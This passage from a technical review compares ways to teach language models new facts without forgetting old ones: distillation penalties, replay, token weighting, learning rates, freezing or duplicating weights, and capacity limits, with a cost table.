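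Suppose the teacher gives the old, wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and the new, correct one 0.01. With λ = 1, training settles at about 0.45 for the old answer and 0.505 for the new one, so the model answers correctly by a small margin. With λ = 10, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.10, and the model keeps giving the old answer however long it trains. At this setting, the new answer can become the more likely one only if the teacher's probability for it is less than 0.1 below its probability for the old answer.

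This may explain why OLMo learned almost nothing under Mousavi and colleagues' original-model penalty (λ = 10) but learned more under their step-wise penalty (λ = 1).

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* uses λ = 1 and a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens both sets of probabilities before comparing them. If the teacher is certain of a wrong answer, the loss is lowest when the right answer has a probability of about 0.63, a margin of roughly 0.5. New facts learned this way might therefore be easy to lose in later fine-tuning, even though the model passes the test at the end of this one. The study doesn't test this by training further on other facts. A penalty on separate replayed text doesn't impose this limit, because it doesn't act directly on the new answers.

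### Penalties compared with replay in theory

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, give a theoretical argument for replay over penalties on changing the model's weights. They analyse a one-layer Transformer that learns how often each part of a name occurs with each answer. In their theory, the penalties affect only how fast the model forgets, while replay changes the weights that training converges to.

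Even a little replay of old data can help. Suppose 4% of a company's employees in the old data have the surname Chen, and none do in the new data. The model's score for the company, given that name, depends on the natural logarithm of this share. Training on the new data alone pushes the share towards zero and the score down without limit. If a tenth of the training text comes from the old data, and the company is equally common in both, the share settles at 0.4%, and its logarithm falls by only about 2.3.

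The claim about penalties can't apply to every kind of penalty. In the self-distillation formula, λ determines the final probabilities as well as the speed of training. The claim fits Mousavi and colleagues' step-wise penalty better, because that penalty slowed OLMo's decline without stopping it. Wang and colleagues also propose a method that finds the parts of new documents the model attends to most, uses them as prompts, and replays what the old model writes in response. This should produce text about the old facts most similar to the new ones, which would rarely come up in ordinary sampling.

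### Training on the words that carry the facts

Much of an ordinary training answer is phrasing that the model doesn't need to learn. Hong and colleagues propose a method that puts more of the training signal on the facts. The model first writes its own answer to a question. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, then scores each word twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without. Words that the correct answer makes more likely get more weight in training. A second loss term trains the model on the names, dates and numbers in the correct answer, with extra weight on those missing from the model's own answer.

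This raised accuracy on the new material from 16.4% to 27.6% and left the general average at 56.5, less than a point below its starting level. When the second term covered the whole correct answer instead of only the factual words, accuracy was 24.8% and the general average was 54.4. Extra training on phrasing seems to have hurt both learning and retention. But the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions on the new material wrong, and Hong and colleagues measured retention only with general tests. They did not test whether the new facts survived later training.

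### Smaller updates

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting without extra data, but takes longer. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a fixed loss, then fine-tuned them at different rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates preserved English better, but once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of updates and brought no further benefit.

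Lowering the learning rate may only partly reduce interference between facts. Suppose each update moves an old fact's margin up or down at random, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate halves each movement but requires twice as many updates. Because random movements partly cancel, their typical total falls by only 29%. If every update moves the margin in the same direction, halving the rate does not change the total.

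When Marek and colleagues mixed replayed text into each batch, the model no longer needed slow training and could learn Spanish at a high learning rate without losing much English. A high learning rate during the original pre-training also reduced later forgetting.

These experiments concern knowledge from pre-training. A lower learning rate may help less with facts learned during fine-tuning, because it reduces how much the model learns as well as how much it forgets.

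### Freezing old weights and adding new ones

Freezing part of a model prevents forgetting mainly to the extent that it prevents learning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations*, training only the attention layers protected the held-out facts but taught almost none of the new ones. Training only the matrices that feed into the units of the feed-forward layers taught 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% of the held-out ones. Freezing is useful when the aim is to teach a style or format. When a model in the same study was fine-tuned on general instructions, its factual accuracy fell by 0.9 points with only the attention layers trained, compared with 7.4 points under ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers still improved the model's answers, but by less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

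LoRA also protects new facts inconsistently. Models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* and *InstructReplay*, but more in the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues tried forcing the adapters for different facts into separate directions and detected no difference.

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, add weights instead of restricting the existing ones. They duplicate every unit in a feed-forward layer and halve each copy's contribution to the output. If Y is the output of the original units and W the matrix that reads it, then:

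Y · ½W + Y · ½W = Y · W

The enlarged model therefore starts with exactly the same behaviour as the original. Training then changes only the new copies.

They fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a model with one billion weights, separately on translation, logical entailment, science questions and mathematics. The enlarged model learned the first three tasks about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, and kept nearly all of its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Mathematics worked better when they also trained some of the original weights, but this caused slight forgetting as they enlarged more layers. A check with a four-billion-weight model gave similar results.

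The test provides little evidence about facts. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, but ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model must have stopped answering in the expected form. The learning rate was also 100 times the one used for full fine-tuning in *InstructReplay*, which may have made the ordinary method look unnecessarily bad.

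As with the frozen weights in *Cortex*, freezing the original units can't guarantee that the model will keep its old answers, because those units supply only half of the layer's output and the trained copies affect every input. When Adila and colleagues added new layers that started at zero, the model forgot badly even with the original weights frozen. Much of the protection must therefore come from starting the new units as copies.

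### Models with no room left

No choice of data or penalty can preserve everything if the weights can't hold both the old knowledge and the new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can store at most about 3 megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, and another on 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

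The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two. In a related test, models near their limit reached the target loss on Spanish under a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. A strong penalty reduced forgetting in these models by limiting what they learned, and some still hadn't reached the target after 100 epochs.

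Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same loss in pre-training. Companies now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this forgetting may affect models in real use. But Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training length and didn't measure it directly.

Single facts take up much less room than a language. If a million invented places are each assigned to one of about 200 countries, the answers take up roughly 8 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights can store 3 billion bits. This may be why Qwen2.5-1.5B could learn a million places with random identifiers and lose only about four points of accuracy on real places.

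### Costs and size of the tests

The methods differ in what they need besides the new data, and the researchers tested them on very different scales:

| Source | Extra data and computation | Extra weights kept | Scale of the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | Generated text, usually in batches a quarter the size of the new-data batches | None | Usually one new task; mostly models up to 46 million weights |
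| *InstructReplay* | About 3 million replayed tokens per model, twice as many sequences per update | None | Three models of about 3 to 4 billion weights, 300 updates |
| *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* | Predictions from a frozen copy for every batch | None | Three models, 8,000 new facts taught together |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stored questions, with new answers before each update | 0.74 million per fact with new units | One model, 50 facts in turn, three seeds |
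| Hong and colleagues | A new answer from the model for each example, scored twice by the teacher | None | Mainly one model with 8 billion weights |
| Adila and colleagues | None | About 60% of the original number, or 30% when enlarging only some layers | One new task at a time, mainly one model with a billion weights |

*InstructReplay* took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model on the biomedical articles, while RAFT, a competing method that rewrites the training answers, took at least 4.8. The original model's replies to the general instructions can be reused for several subjects, so they only need to be generated once.

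The total number of replayed questions grows faster than the number of facts. If each update replays one question for every earlier fact, teaching 50 facts takes 1,225 replayed questions, while teaching 10,000 takes about 50 million. Replaying only a sample would reduce this number, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how small a sample would be enough. The new units for 50 facts add about 37 million weights to the 14-billion-weight model, which is negligible, but 10,000 facts at the same rate would add 7.4 billion. Rank-1 adapters avoid this growth because they can be merged into the existing matrices, though they preserved the facts less well.
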